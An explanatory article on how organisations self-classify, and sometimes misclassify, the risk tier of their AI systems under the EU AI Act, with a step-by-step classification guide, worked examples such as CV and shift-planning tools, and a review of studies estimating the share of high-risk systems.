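# How organisations misclassify the risk tier of their own AI systems

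## What a risk tier is and who assigns it

A risk tier is a legal or policy category that sets how many duties apply to an AI system. Many of the rules that use tiers let the organisation that will bear the duties choose the tier, which is called self-classification. The results are not always consistent. In *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), a survey by the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), three Dutch government bodies reported software for comparing fingerprints. Under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), one rated it minimal-risk, another limited-risk and the third high-risk. The auditors point out that the three bodies may use the software for different things. In that case every rating could be correct, because the Act attaches the tier to the use, not the software. If the uses are the same, at least two of the ratings are wrong.

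Most accounts give the AI Act four tiers. Minimal-risk systems carry no duties under the Act. Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI. High-risk systems must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, transparency, accuracy and robustness. The top tier is prohibited practices, which nobody may sell or use. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, count only three levels, since some legal scholars deny that limited risk is a level of its own. That view has merit because the transparency duties attach to features such as talking to people, so a chatbot that screens job applicants can carry them on top of the high-risk duties. Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, built a web questionnaire for classifying systems and had to let a single system fall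 into both categories.

A tier is also a poor measure of how dangerous a system is. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and the severity of harm, but according to Gasiola and colleagues, neither the Act's impact assessment nor the European Commission's later guidelines gave a method for calculating it. Much of classification is comparing a system's use with lists in the law. A minimal-risk system can still breach people's privacy or treat them unfairly, and data protection law applies to it whatever its tier.

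### Why the organisation makes the choice

The number of AI systems is one reason not to have a regulator assign every tier. In the Dutch survey, 69 respondents in central government listed 433 systems, of which 120 were in use and most of the others were current or finished experiments. An authority that had to rule on each system before use, across the public and private sectors of 27 countries, would need a very large staff or would delay many harmless tools.

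A regulator would also start with less information. Classification depends heavily on the intended purpose, which is the use the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Schnitzer and colleagues watched people classify their own systems and found that they were more confident when that purpose was clear, and often struggled when a system had many functions or was still in development. An outsider would presumably struggle more. The drawback of self-classification is that the organisation choosing the tier also writes the description on which the tier depends. The European Commission tries to limit this in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under these guidelines, a clause in the terms of service that excludes high-risk uses does not keep a system out of the high-risk tier if the provider's own examples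 or marketing promote those uses.

Outside review would also have been hard to provide. Recital 125 of the Act, which the German data protection firm DATUREX reproduces, lets most providers of high-risk systems outside product law check their own compliance, except for biometrics. It cites professional certifiers' limited experience in this field and the different nature of the risks. The recital concerns whether a high-risk system meets its requirements, which is checked after the tier is chosen. But if legislators thought certifiers weren't ready to review high-risk systems, they could hardly have asked them to review all other systems too.

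The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postpones the high-risk rules, including the classification rule in Article 6, citing delays in technical standards and in national authorities. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Organisations that classify a system as high-risk in 2026 are therefore preparing for duties that do not yet bind them, whereas the original prohibitions have applied since February 2025.

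The Commission's draft makes the provider responsible for the assessment, which is supervised by market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that check products already on the market. Article 6 of the Act, in the Commission's online edition, lets a provider treat a system in a listed high-risk area as not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm. The provider doesn't need prior approval of its reasons, but it must write them down before the system goes on the market, register the system, and give the reasons to a national authority on request.

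### Who classifies under four regimes

An AI system can fall under several tiered regimes at once, and a different party chooses the tier under each one. Under data protection law, that party is the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The controller must decide whether it needs a written data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which EU and UK law requires before processing likely to pose a high risk to people. Government AI policies vary by country, and the table uses the US federal policy as its example.

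| Regime | Who classifies | Tiers | What a higher tier adds | Who checks, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The provider | Minimal, limited, high-risk, prohibited | Transparency duties, then the full high-risk requirements, then a ban | Market surveillance authorities, mostly after sale; an outside assessor before sale for some products and biometric systems |
| EU medical device law | The manufacturer | Classes I, IIa, IIb and III | More evidence and closer outside assessment | A notified body (an independent assessor) before sale for the higher classes; national authorities after sale |
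| EU and UK data protection law | The data controller | DPIA needed or not needed | A written assessment before processing starts | The data protection authority, usually afterwards; beforehand if the DPIA shows a high risk that the controller cannot reduce |
| US federal AI policy | The agency | High-impact or not, with some uses presumed high-impact | Testing, an impact assessment and monitoring | Mainly officials of the same agency, before and during use |

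Schnitzer and colleagues note that the AI Act and device law both sort products into named categories with set duties, while the EU's data protection law uses a qualitative threshold. They find classification less certain under the AI Act than under device law, where manufacturers can draw on detailed rules and decades of practice.

The table also shows why calling an organisation the "deployer" does little to establish whether it chooses the tier. Under the AI Act, a deployer uses an AI system in its own work, but the provider normally chooses the tier. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The Act's definition of a provider, which Springlex reproduces, includes public authorities and agencies, so a ministry that builds an AI system for its own staff is both provider and deployer. This is common. Of the 287 systems that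 the Dutch bodies were using or trying out, they had built 115 entirely in-house and bought 83. The supplier is generally responsible for the tier of a bought system. Specialists sometimes confuse the two roles. Gasiola and colleagues write that "providers and deployers" may use the exemption in Article 6, although the article requires only the provider to document it.

Suppose a hospital buys software that marks possible fractures on X-rays. The company that makes it chooses the device class, as manufacturer, and the AI Act tier, as provider. The hospital chooses neither, but it controls its patients' data, so it must decide whether its use of the software calls for a DPIA. If the manufacturer picks too low a device class, it may also take the software out of the AI Act's high-risk tier, because a medical device enters that tier through product law only if that law requires a third-party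 assessment.

### Four ways a classification fails

The simplest failure is that nobody assessed the system. Organisations could not give a tier for 42 of the 287 Dutch systems, though these were at least on a list. One body told the auditors that IT products now contain AI so often that it could easily buy some without noticing. Such a system would have no classification file for a reviewer to correct, and the organisation would need an inventory to find it.

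In other cases somebody did assess the system and decided that it fell outside the Act, perhaps because the software did not count as AI or because an exclusion applied, such as the one for military use. Schnitzer and colleagues added "out of scope" to their questionnaire as a separate result because the Act's own tiers do not include it. Their participants often could not tell whether a system met the Act's definition of AI. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on that definition help somewhat, but they exclude systems with a "limited capacity" to analyse patterns without defining the phrase. An error here may leave little trace, because the duty in Article 6 to document and register covers providers that accept that their system belongs to a listed area and claim the exemption, but not providers that decide they have no AI system.

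An organisation can also accept that the rules apply, work through them and still choose the wrong tier. Schnitzer and colleagues studied 78 employees of one large industrial company, 11 of them under observation and 67 working alone. Of the 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of these named the question of whether any of 20 EU product laws covers the system and demands a third-party assessment. The term "safety component" also caused trouble, since the AI Act and the EU's machinery law define it differently and an engineer who knows one definition may apply it under the other law. Some mistakes were towards too high a tier. When asked about prohibited practices, several participants thought of ways somebody might misuse their system, although the question was about its intended use. The study recorded difficulty and confidence, but not an error rate. Because participants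 worked without the company's legal experts, it probably describes a small firm better than a large one with a compliance department.

Finally, a correct tier can become wrong through use drift, when the system's use changes after classification. A company might buy a tool for summarising meetings, and a year later its personnel department might be using it to rank job applicants. The original classification was correct, so an auditor who read only that file would pass it. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a deployer who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk may take on the provider's obligations, including responsibility for the tier, even if it did not build the system.

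### What errors cost and how to count them

Underclassification, placing a system in a lower tier than the rules require, takes protection away from the people the organisation uses the system on. If a benefits agency wrongly treats a high-risk system as minimal-risk, it will not apply the Act's requirements on data quality and accuracy, or assess the system's effects on fundamental rights, as public bodies must before using a high-risk system. The organisation also risks a penalty and may have to rebuild or withdraw a system that people rely on.

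Overclassification, the opposite error, wastes money and attention. A provider that wrongly classifies its system as high-risk pays for documentation and controls that the law does not require, and one that wrongly classifies it as prohibited may abandon a lawful product. EU legislators used Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 to change the definition of "safety component". In the recitals, they say the old definition was too unclear for providers to apply and risked putting more systems in the high-risk tier than the Act's approach justified. The new definition ties a safety function to the purpose of preventing or reducing risks to health, safety or property, and excludes functions that serve only convenience or efficiency.

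Counting either error requires comparing the organisation's chosen tier with a reference classification, the tier that independent reviewers assign. Without one, the fingerprint ratings show only a difference. Even with one, the overall agreement rate can mislead. Suppose reviewers rate ten of an organisation's 100 systems as high-risk and the other 90 as minimal-risk. If the organisation rates all 100 as minimal-risk, it agrees with the reviewers in 90% of cases but misses every high-risk system. A useful audit therefore separately reports the share of high-risk systems the organisation rated too low and the share of the others it rated too high.

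The *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) reports recall and precision for software that predicts the risk tier of written scenarios. For the high-risk label, recall was 0.88, meaning the software found 88 of every 100 scenarios that the dataset labels high-risk. Precision was 0.82, so 18 of every 100 scenarios it called high-risk had a different label. The software had more trouble separating limited from minimal risk, and often mistook each for the other depending on the choice of keywords. These scores are only as reliable as the dataset's labels, and the scenarios were generated for the benchmark, whereas descriptions of real systems are vaguer.

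Reviewers also disagree. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), five experts assessed two open-source systems. All five rated a hiring tool high-risk, but for a segmentation tool, three said high-risk, one said prohibited and one could not tell. A provider that had called the segmentation tool high-risk would be right according to three experts but would have underclassified it according to the one who said prohibited. An error rate based only on the majority vote leaves out this disagreement and so looks more certain than it is.

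Agreement among reviewers does not prove that they are right. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), in which four raters sorted 87 of the Act's requirements by type, treats agreement among people with the same professional background as a sign of consistency, not validity. Engineers may share a misunderstanding that a lawyer would catch, and the reverse also happens. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the Commission's guidelines are not binding. A reference classification also needs a date, because a component that reviewers correctly classified as high-risk under the 2024 text may not be high-risk under the July 2026 definition.

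## Classifying a system under the EU AI Act, step by step

A provider classifies a system under the AI Act by answering six questions. Is the software an AI system that the Act covers? Does the Act prohibit the practice? Does product safety law put the system in the high-risk tier? Does Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, include the system's intended purpose? If it does, does the system meet one of the four conditions for the exemption in Article 6(3)? Does the system profile people, which would rule out the exemption?

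The European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, give the most detailed help with these questions. They came out more than three months after the 2 February deadline (Hogan Lovells, *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems*). The consultation closed on 23 June, and the Commission appears not to have adopted a final text by early December. The guidelines will not be binding, but Jones Day expects market surveillance authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). Anyone using the draft has to read it alongside Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July and left parts of the draft on safety components and machinery out of date.

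### Start with the intended purpose

Most of the six questions depend on the system's intended purpose, so it helps to write that down first. The provider must assess this purpose before the system goes on the market or into service, and must describe the purpose consistently in all its materials.

General-purpose tools are hard to classify. If a provider presents a tool as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. On this reading, a writing assistant advertised for every team in a business is also intended for the personnel department, so it is high-risk unless all the provider's materials exclude uses such as screening job applicants.

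That reading is open to challenge because the Act defines intended purpose as the use the provider specifies and treats foreseeable misuse as outside it. A court might decide that a provider who says nothing about hiring does not intend the system for that use. Until a court does, a provider that wants to stay out of the high-risk tier should name the excluded uses concretely and make sure its salespeople do not promote them.

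### Is it an AI system that the Act covers?

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Under the definition, such a system "may" adapt after deployment, so a model that learns nothing after release can still qualify. An engineer could easily overlook the word "may" and mistake such a model for ordinary software.

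The opposite mistake is to count all automation as AI. The European Commission notes that not every automated decision-making system meets the definition, and a payroll program that only applies formulas written by people probably doesn't.

The Act exempts some AI systems because of their purpose, such as those developed and used solely for scientific research. A university loses this exemption if it builds a model for a research project and then uses it to rank applicants. A provider that concludes at this step that its system is exempt should keep a short note of its reasons, even though the exemption rules do not require one.

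### Does the Act prohibit the practice?

The European Commission's *AI Act* page counts nine prohibited practices. Eight have applied since February 2025:

- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- assessing or predicting the risk that an individual will commit a crime
- untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases
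- emotion recognition in workplaces and schools
- biometric categorisation to deduce certain protected characteristics
- real-time remote biometric identification for law enforcement in public places

The ninth, generating non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, has applied since 2 December 2026.

These are short descriptions of longer legal tests, several of which have exceptions. A provider can go wrong by finding its system in Annex III and stopping there. Annex III lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, but the Act bans it in workplaces except for medical or safety reasons. A firm selling software that infers call-centre workers' moods from their voices might see only the Annex III entry and prepare for the high-risk requirements. The European Commission similarly warns that uses listed under biometrics, policing and migration may still be unlawful under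 other rules.

For most of the bans, the provider should consider the system's intended use, not every way somebody might abuse it. The ninth ban, however, can apply even to results the provider never intended. Under the amendment that the European Parliament and Council adopted in July, a provider may not market an image generator that produces such material as a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, unless it has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Some participants in Schnitzer and colleagues' study imagined how people might misuse their systems, which was a mistake in the study but would be appropriate when checking this ban.

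### Does product law make the system high-risk?

Annex I lists EU product safety laws covering products including toys, lifts, gas appliances, radio equipment, medical devices and vehicles. A system is high-risk under Article 6(1) only if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the product is required to undergo a third-party conformity assessment. This assessment is an outside check that the product meets the law's requirements.

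A component can be a safety component because of its purpose, like a camera system that stops a robot when somebody walks too close. It can also be one because its failure would endanger people or property, whatever its purpose. The European Commission gives the example of AI that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance to save energy. This AI is a safety component if a malfunction could cause a fire or an explosion, or produce carbon monoxide. AI that only plans heating times around a household's habits is not a safety component, because a malfunction would only leave a room cold or raise the heating bill.

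Providers who consider only the purpose will misjudge the gas appliance, and the July amendment may make this mistake more common. The new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of functions such as convenience, efficiency or performance. A hurried reader may stop there and miss Article 6(1b), which reverses the exclusion for any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

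Article 6(1b) does not mention property, although the definition of a safety component still does. An efficiency tool whose failure could damage only goods may therefore now fall outside the high-risk tier, even though it would be a safety component under the draft guidelines. The final guidelines will need to resolve this conflict.

The condition about outside assessment causes a different error. Some product laws let manufacturers check their own products if they follow harmonised standards, which are technical standards that EU law accepts as evidence of compliance. A toy maker using that option might conclude that its AI cannot be high-risk because no outsider assesses the toy. According to the European Commission, the manufacturer's choice of procedure does not change the tier. The condition is met if the law subjects this kind of product to outside assessment or to an equivalent check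 based on mandatory standards. Under the July amendment, however, an outside assessment does not count if the law requires it only for risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

The amendment also confirms that a high-risk label does not by itself require the toy maker to use an outside assessor. But the toy maker can check its own product only if it applies harmonised standards, or official common specifications, that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared. Until more do, self-assessment is mostly unavailable in practice.

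The July amendment moved machinery law to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. A safety component in a machine can still be high-risk under Article 6(1), but its detailed requirements will come from machinery law, which the Commission must update in time for 2 August 2028. A manufacturer misclassifies its machines if it reads this change as a complete exclusion and drops them from its list of high-risk systems.

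Whatever the product, a system that is high-risk under Article 6(1) cannot use the Article 6(3) exemption, however minor its task.

### Does Annex III list the use?

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education; employment; essential services and benefits; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and justice and democratic processes. Only the uses it lists within each area are high-risk. In education, these are deciding on admission, evaluating learning, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour by students. Software that plans a school's room bookings is used in education but does none of these things, so classifying it as high-risk would be overclassification.

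Providers are more likely to underclassify a system when they reason that a person makes the final decision. The European Commission says human involvement cannot take a system out of Annex III, because it does not change the system's purpose. Human oversight is itself one of the requirements for high-risk systems. Adding an approval button to benefits-eligibility software therefore helps the provider meet those requirements, but the software remains high-risk.

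Law firms' summaries of the draft guidelines can blur the difference between a use that Annex III doesn't list and one that is listed but exempt. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* calls material influence on employment decisions the key issue. Under the draft's general rules, influence matters mainly when a provider claims an exemption, after accepting that Annex III lists the use. A provider that misses this distinction may decide that Annex III doesn't cover a tool with little influence, and so fail to document and register it.

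Some entries cover only the evaluation of natural persons, meaning human beings rather than companies. Software that assesses companies' creditworthiness from their accounts is not high-risk, but scoring companies does not exempt software that also scores people. The position of sole traders is unclear. The European Commission says that they count as natural persons in their commercial activity, but it also gives the example of a credit score for the owner of an unincorporated business, which it treats as not high-risk if the software uses only business data. A provider in this market would be wise to ask the Commission's AI Act service desk, which takes questions about classification.

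Other entries cover public authorities and anyone acting on their behalf, which can include private contractors. A contractor acts on an authority's behalf if the authority delegated the activity to it or asked for its support in specific cases. An accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering because the law requires it to is acting for itself, so its software is not high-risk under the law enforcement heading.

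A provider might also try to divide a system into harmless parts. Under the draft, components that together serve a listed use count as one system if their combined output materially influences decisions about individuals. The same applies to AI agents that carry out a series of linked actions. If one component collects documents, another summarises them and a third recommends a decision, the provider has to classify what they do together.

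### Does the system meet an exemption condition?

A provider can treat an Annex III system as not high-risk if the system meets one of four conditions. The examples in this table come from the draft guidelines.

| Condition | A task that can qualify | A task that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Labelling documents as more or less useful to the person deciding |
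| Improving completed human work | Flagging contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed eligibility checks for quality control | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
| Preparatory task | Giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions | Recommending a decision in the officer's case |

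The European Commission recognises no assessment of risk separate from the four conditions, so a provider cannot exempt a system by arguing that it is safe. For example, a developer cannot exempt a ranking tool by showing that its rankings are accurate. A system that meets a condition does not have to be free of all risk, but the Commission wants the conditions read narrowly, and in light of the requirement that the system should not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

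"Preparatory task" is probably the easiest condition to stretch, since almost any software that runs before a human decision can seem preparatory. Under the draft, whether a task qualifies depends on how close it is to the decision and what kind of output it produces. Indexing or searching files can qualify, as can providing general information that an official may consult, but a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case cannot, even if the official is free to ignore it. A procedural task may also take place during the assessment, provided it is clearly defined and limited.

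Under the condition on completed work, the system must refine the result of a human activity that is already finished. The refinement should not change anyone's rights or legal or economic position. Software that marks an inconsistency in a written decision can meet the condition, but software that rewrites the decision to reach a different conclusion would not.

Pattern detection allows the system a larger role, because it can compare a completed assessment with earlier ones and may lead a person to change the result. That person has to review the case properly, considering both the evidence behind the original assessment and the system's output. The system should therefore explain what differs, not merely raise a flag. If staff accept its flags without review, the provider's claim looks weak.

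### Does it profile people?

An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the four conditions. The Act uses the definition of profiling in EU data protection law, which covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of a person, such as work performance, economic situation, health, reliability or behaviour. A provider could therefore save time by checking for profiling before it studies the four conditions.

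The European Commission counts the processing of personal data as profiling only if it involves some prediction, assessment or judgement about the person, so merely grouping people by age or height need not qualify. A customs system that estimates the risk of a consignment from its route, container number and description evaluates goods rather than people.

Organisations can miss profiling if they look only at the people the decision concerns. The draft describes recruitment software that compares current hiring decisions with past ones to find inconsistencies. This could meet the condition on detecting patterns, but the software also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. That is profiling, so the system is high-risk even though it never scores an applicant.

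### When the result takes effect

The high-risk rules start to apply on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. But if a provider has lawfully marketed at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. While a system is exempt in this way, an organisation should record it as high-risk with no duties yet. If the organisation records it as not high-risk, it may overlook the duties when a redesign triggers them.

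### What a provider must document and register

A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment and register itself and the system in an EU database. The Act prescribes no format for the assessment. To let somebody else check the result, the file would need at least:

- the intended purpose, with the sales materials that describe it
- the Annex III entry that covers the system
- the condition the provider relies on
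- the reasons why the system does not profile anyone
- a description of any larger process the system feeds
- the date and the version of the law

In November 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the registration duty for exempted systems. The European Parliament and Council kept the duty but deleted two of the nine items a provider had to enter: a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of member states where the system is available. The provider must still enter the system's intended purpose and the condition it relies on for the exemption.

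The main argument against registration is the burden it puts on providers. If a provider is right to claim the exemption, its system poses no significant risk. The provider has to write the assessment anyway, and an authority that has doubts can ask for it. Registration also does nothing about providers that wrongly believe their system is outside Annex III, because they never claim the exemption, so the burden falls on those that recognised Annex III applied.

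In the recitals to the amendment, legislators nevertheless call registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. The case for registration seems stronger, because an authority can request an assessment only from a provider it knows about, and the database lists providers. Journalists and people affected by a system can also consult the database, but entries for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control are in a non-public section.

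However, the shortened entry is a poor compromise. It omits the summary of the provider's reasons, which would have been the most useful item for spotting a bad claim. Adding it would take little effort, since the provider has already written those reasons down. An entry that describes a recruitment tool as performing a "preparatory task" gives a reader little to check.

On a literal reading, the registration duty has applied since August 2026, because it is in Section 5 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems and the postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3. But the duty concerns providers who rely on Article 6(3), which does not apply to Annex III systems until December 2027, so it presumably has no practical effect before then.

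### Two shift planners and two CV tools

Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) notes that the draft sorts its Annex III examples into uses that are high-risk, not high-risk, or listed but exempt. Software for shift planning and recruitment can fall into any of these groups.

A supermarket chain might buy software that predicts how many customers will arrive each hour and tells managers how many cashiers they need. The software infers predictions from data, so it is an AI system. The Act doesn't prohibit it, and it is not a safety component. The relevant part of Annex III is point 4, on employment. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* describes this point as covering recruitment, promotion and dismissal, other decisions about the terms of work, allocating tasks based on behaviour or personal traits, and tracking or assessing workers' performance. The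 software's predictions are about customers rather than workers, so the system is not high-risk. Because Annex III does not list this use, the provider needs no exemption and has nothing to register.

A second product uses attendance and sales records to predict which employees will be punctual and sell the most, and gives them the busiest shifts. Annex III covers this use because the software allocates work based on individual behaviour. The software also profiles employees by evaluating their reliability and performance, so the system is high-risk whether or not a manager changes the rota. The provider might call the rota preparatory because a manager approves it, but the software makes a specific proposal about each person.

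Many real products probably fall between these two. One might forecast customer numbers, then assign named employees to shifts using only their contracted hours and stated availability. Contracted hours and availability are not behaviour or traits in the ordinary sense, which suggests that the product is not high-risk. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High Risk AI* cautions that routine operational tools can fall outside the rules, but not if their outputs materially affect workers' rights or prospects. If the rota determines how many paid hours people get each week, it begins to look like a decision about their terms of work. The provider should document its reasoning even if it concludes that the system is not high-risk.

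The first CV tool converts applicants' CVs into a common layout, with the same headings in the same order. Its purpose is recruitment, which Annex III lists, so it is high-risk unless an exemption applies. The Act gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task. WSGR Data Advisor's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026) reports a similar example from the draft guidelines, a system that organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it more easily. The tool processes personal data but makes no judgement about anyone, and it is exempt. Like the customer forecaster, it is not high-risk, but because it relies on an exemption, the provider must document the assessment and register the system.

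That result holds only if the tool does nothing more than reformat. If it shortens CVs by leaving out jobs classed as irrelevant, it is evaluating their content. In a similar example about visa files, the European Commission allows scanning, filing and marking exact duplicates, but not hiding documents or labelling them as more or less useful. A CV tool that infers that an applicant is "senior" or "likely to leave" is profiling.

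The second CV tool scores applicants against a job description and ranks them. Annex III lists this use as well, but a score or ranking is a value judgement, so the tool does more than a narrow procedural task. It also evaluates each applicant specifically, which is more than a preparatory task. And it profiles applicants, because it uses personal data to predict how suitable they are. The tool is therefore high-risk, even if a recruiter reads every CV and makes every decision.

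A search function is harder to classify. The Act's recitals name searching as a typical preparatory task, but search results usually appear in some order. If a recruiter searches for "forklift licence" and gets the matching CVs in alphabetical order, the exemption probably applies. If the software orders them by each person's predicted fit for the job, it is ranking applicants, even if the provider calls this search. If a provider sells the reformatting tool and the ranking tool as a single package, the package is high-risk, because together they influence who gets an interview.

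### How an authority can reopen the decision

Article 80 of the Act requires a market surveillance authority to evaluate a system that its provider exempted under Article 6(3) if the authority has sufficient reason to believe the system is high-risk. The authority must evaluate the system against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines, so the guidelines matter in practice even though they are not binding.

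Suppose a provider registered its CV software as performing a narrow procedural task, and a rejected applicant complains that the software ranked her last. The authority can compare the database entry with the provider's brochure, which advertises "the best candidates first" to recruiters, and ask for the written assessment. If that assessment describes only reformatting, the brochure may be enough to show that the stated purpose was incomplete.

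If the authority concludes that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to bring it into compliance and can set a deadline. The provider has to correct every affected system it has made available anywhere in the EU. If the system is in use in other countries, the authority informs the Commission and the other member states. If the provider does not act in time, the authority can restrict the system or take it off the market. The provider also faces fines if it misses the deadline, or if it misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk requirements.

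The AI Office, a body within the Commission, has exclusive responsibility, rather than national authorities, for many systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose AI model, and for AI built into very large online platforms. A national authority that suspects that one of these systems was wrongly exempted can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can also obtain the provider's documentation, but under the amended Act they must request it from the market surveillance authority.

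Article 80 concerns systems that a provider exempted under Article 6(3). It does not expressly cover a provider that decided that its software was not AI or that Annex III did not list its use. In those cases, an authority would presumably have to rely on its general powers to investigate and correct breaches of the Act. It would also have to find the system without the database.

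## How often AI Act classifications are wrong or disputed

Nobody appears to have measured how often providers choose the wrong tier under the AI Act. Several studies report percentages that a reader could mistake for an error rate, but most of these are the share of systems that are high-risk or the share that researchers could not classify.

Neither share measures how many classifications are wrong. Suppose 20 of 100 systems are high-risk. If providers rate ten of those as minimal-risk and ten of the other 80 as high-risk, the declared share is still 20%, but 20 classifications are wrong. An unclear case may also have been classified correctly. Researchers working from a company's website may lack a fact that the company knows, and a provider may choose the right tier on a point that lawyers still dispute.

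### The share that is high-risk

Before any provider had to classify a system, the European Commission estimated in the impact assessment for its 2021 proposal that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. The estimate mattered because high-risk systems carry most of the Act's costs. Researchers supporting the impact assessment estimated that a firm with 50 employees would spend €216,000 to €319,000 on compliance for one product in the first year. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?* (2026) includes both estimates and is the largest attempt so far to check the 5–15% figure.

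Voss (2022), a member of the European Parliament, questioned the estimate early on. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act*, Voss called the proposal's definition of high-risk systems expansive and asked for a substitute assessment. Three groups have since classified collections of AI systems themselves.

In *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), Hauer, Krafft and colleagues worked with experts in law and computer science to classify AI products and projects from a German online list. appliedAI's *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023) covers 106 systems for ordinary business functions such as purchasing and marketing. appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in industry, developed its classification method with partner companies. The Bavarian digital ministry funded a later study of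 628 German AI startups by a related non-profit, the appliedAI Institute for Europe.

| Source | What it counted | Version of the law | High-risk | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission (forecast) | AI applications | 2021 proposal | 5–15% | No estimate |
| Hauer and colleagues | German AI products and projects | 2021 proposal | Part of the roughly 30% that the Act would regulate | Not given as a share |
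| appliedAI | 106 business systems | Drafts from 2021 and 2022 | 18% | 40% |
| appliedAI Institute for Europe | 628 startups | Act as adopted in 2024 | 25.4% of the 559 classified | 11% of all 628 |

These percentages depend heavily on which systems the researchers chose. In appliedAI's sample, nine of the ten systems for human resources were high-risk, but none of the 14 for marketing and sales were. The sample contains between eight and 14 systems for each business function, regardless of how many are in use across the economy. A sample with more recruitment tools would have given a higher overall percentage of high-risk systems. Hauer and colleagues also warn that their list is not representative.

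The 2026 study has a larger sample and uses the adopted law. The appliedAI Institute for Europe collected 2,451 use cases from the startups' websites and product materials. It assigned each use case a tier by a vote of five language models, and human reviewers checked the results. Of the 559 startups that the institute could classify, 142 were high-risk, 147 had only transparency duties and 270 were low-risk. The institute found no prohibited systems. It concludes that the European Commission's 5–15% range does not apply to German AI startups.

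The institute's figures don't establish whether the European Commission underestimated the share of high-risk applications. The Commission estimated a share of applications, but the institute counted startups and classified each by its riskiest use case. A startup with three harmless products and one high-risk product therefore counts as high-risk. If each of the 142 high-risk startups had only one high-risk use case, these would make up about 6% of the 2,451 use cases, near the bottom of the Commission's range. The real share is probably higher, since a company that sells one recruitment tool may well sell another.

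The institute also left out the Article 6(3) exemption because there was no guidance on it at the time, so it would have counted exempt systems, such as a tool that only reformats CVs, as high-risk. The 25.4% figure is therefore too high by an unknown amount.

The July 2026 amendment may lower the share further. Besides changing deadlines, the final text narrowed the definition of a safety component, which could take some of the startups' products out of the high-risk tier. The institute had expected no material effect on its results because it understood the amendment to change deadlines but not the classification rules.

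### The share that is unclear

The share of unclear cases fell from 40% in the 2023 study to 11% in the 2026 study. This does not show that the law became clearer, because the studies used different samples and involved different kinds of uncertainty, and one counted systems while the other counted startups.

In 2023, many of the problems came from unclear wording in the law. appliedAI could not tell whether a company that must look for money laundering acts "on behalf of" a public authority. It also could not tell when recommending work to an employee becomes allocating a task, or whether software that predicts when a machine will need repair is a component of that machine. If all 42 unclear systems were high-risk, the high-risk share in the sample would be 58% instead of 18%. After discussions with European institutions, appliedAI thought most of them could fall into the lower tier.

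The European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines have since settled the money-laundering question by specifying that the company acts for itself. Further guidance and court decisions can reduce this kind of uncertainty for every provider with the same problem.

The examples from 2026 are mostly unclear because facts are missing. One startup sells software that tracks human movement in video for sports organisations and clinics, and the reviewers could not tell whether it can also identify people. Another sells an AI agent that monitors the news, but its description is unclear about whether the agent writes text, which would bring transparency duties, or only selects articles. Both startups presumably know the answer, so an outside researcher's figure of 11% is a poor estimate of how many providers are unsure.

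Some facts are harder for the provider to establish, too. A third startup sells battery-analysis software whose tier may depend on whether a customer uses it for a safety function in critical infrastructure. The startup may not know this until it has customers, and two customers may use the software differently.

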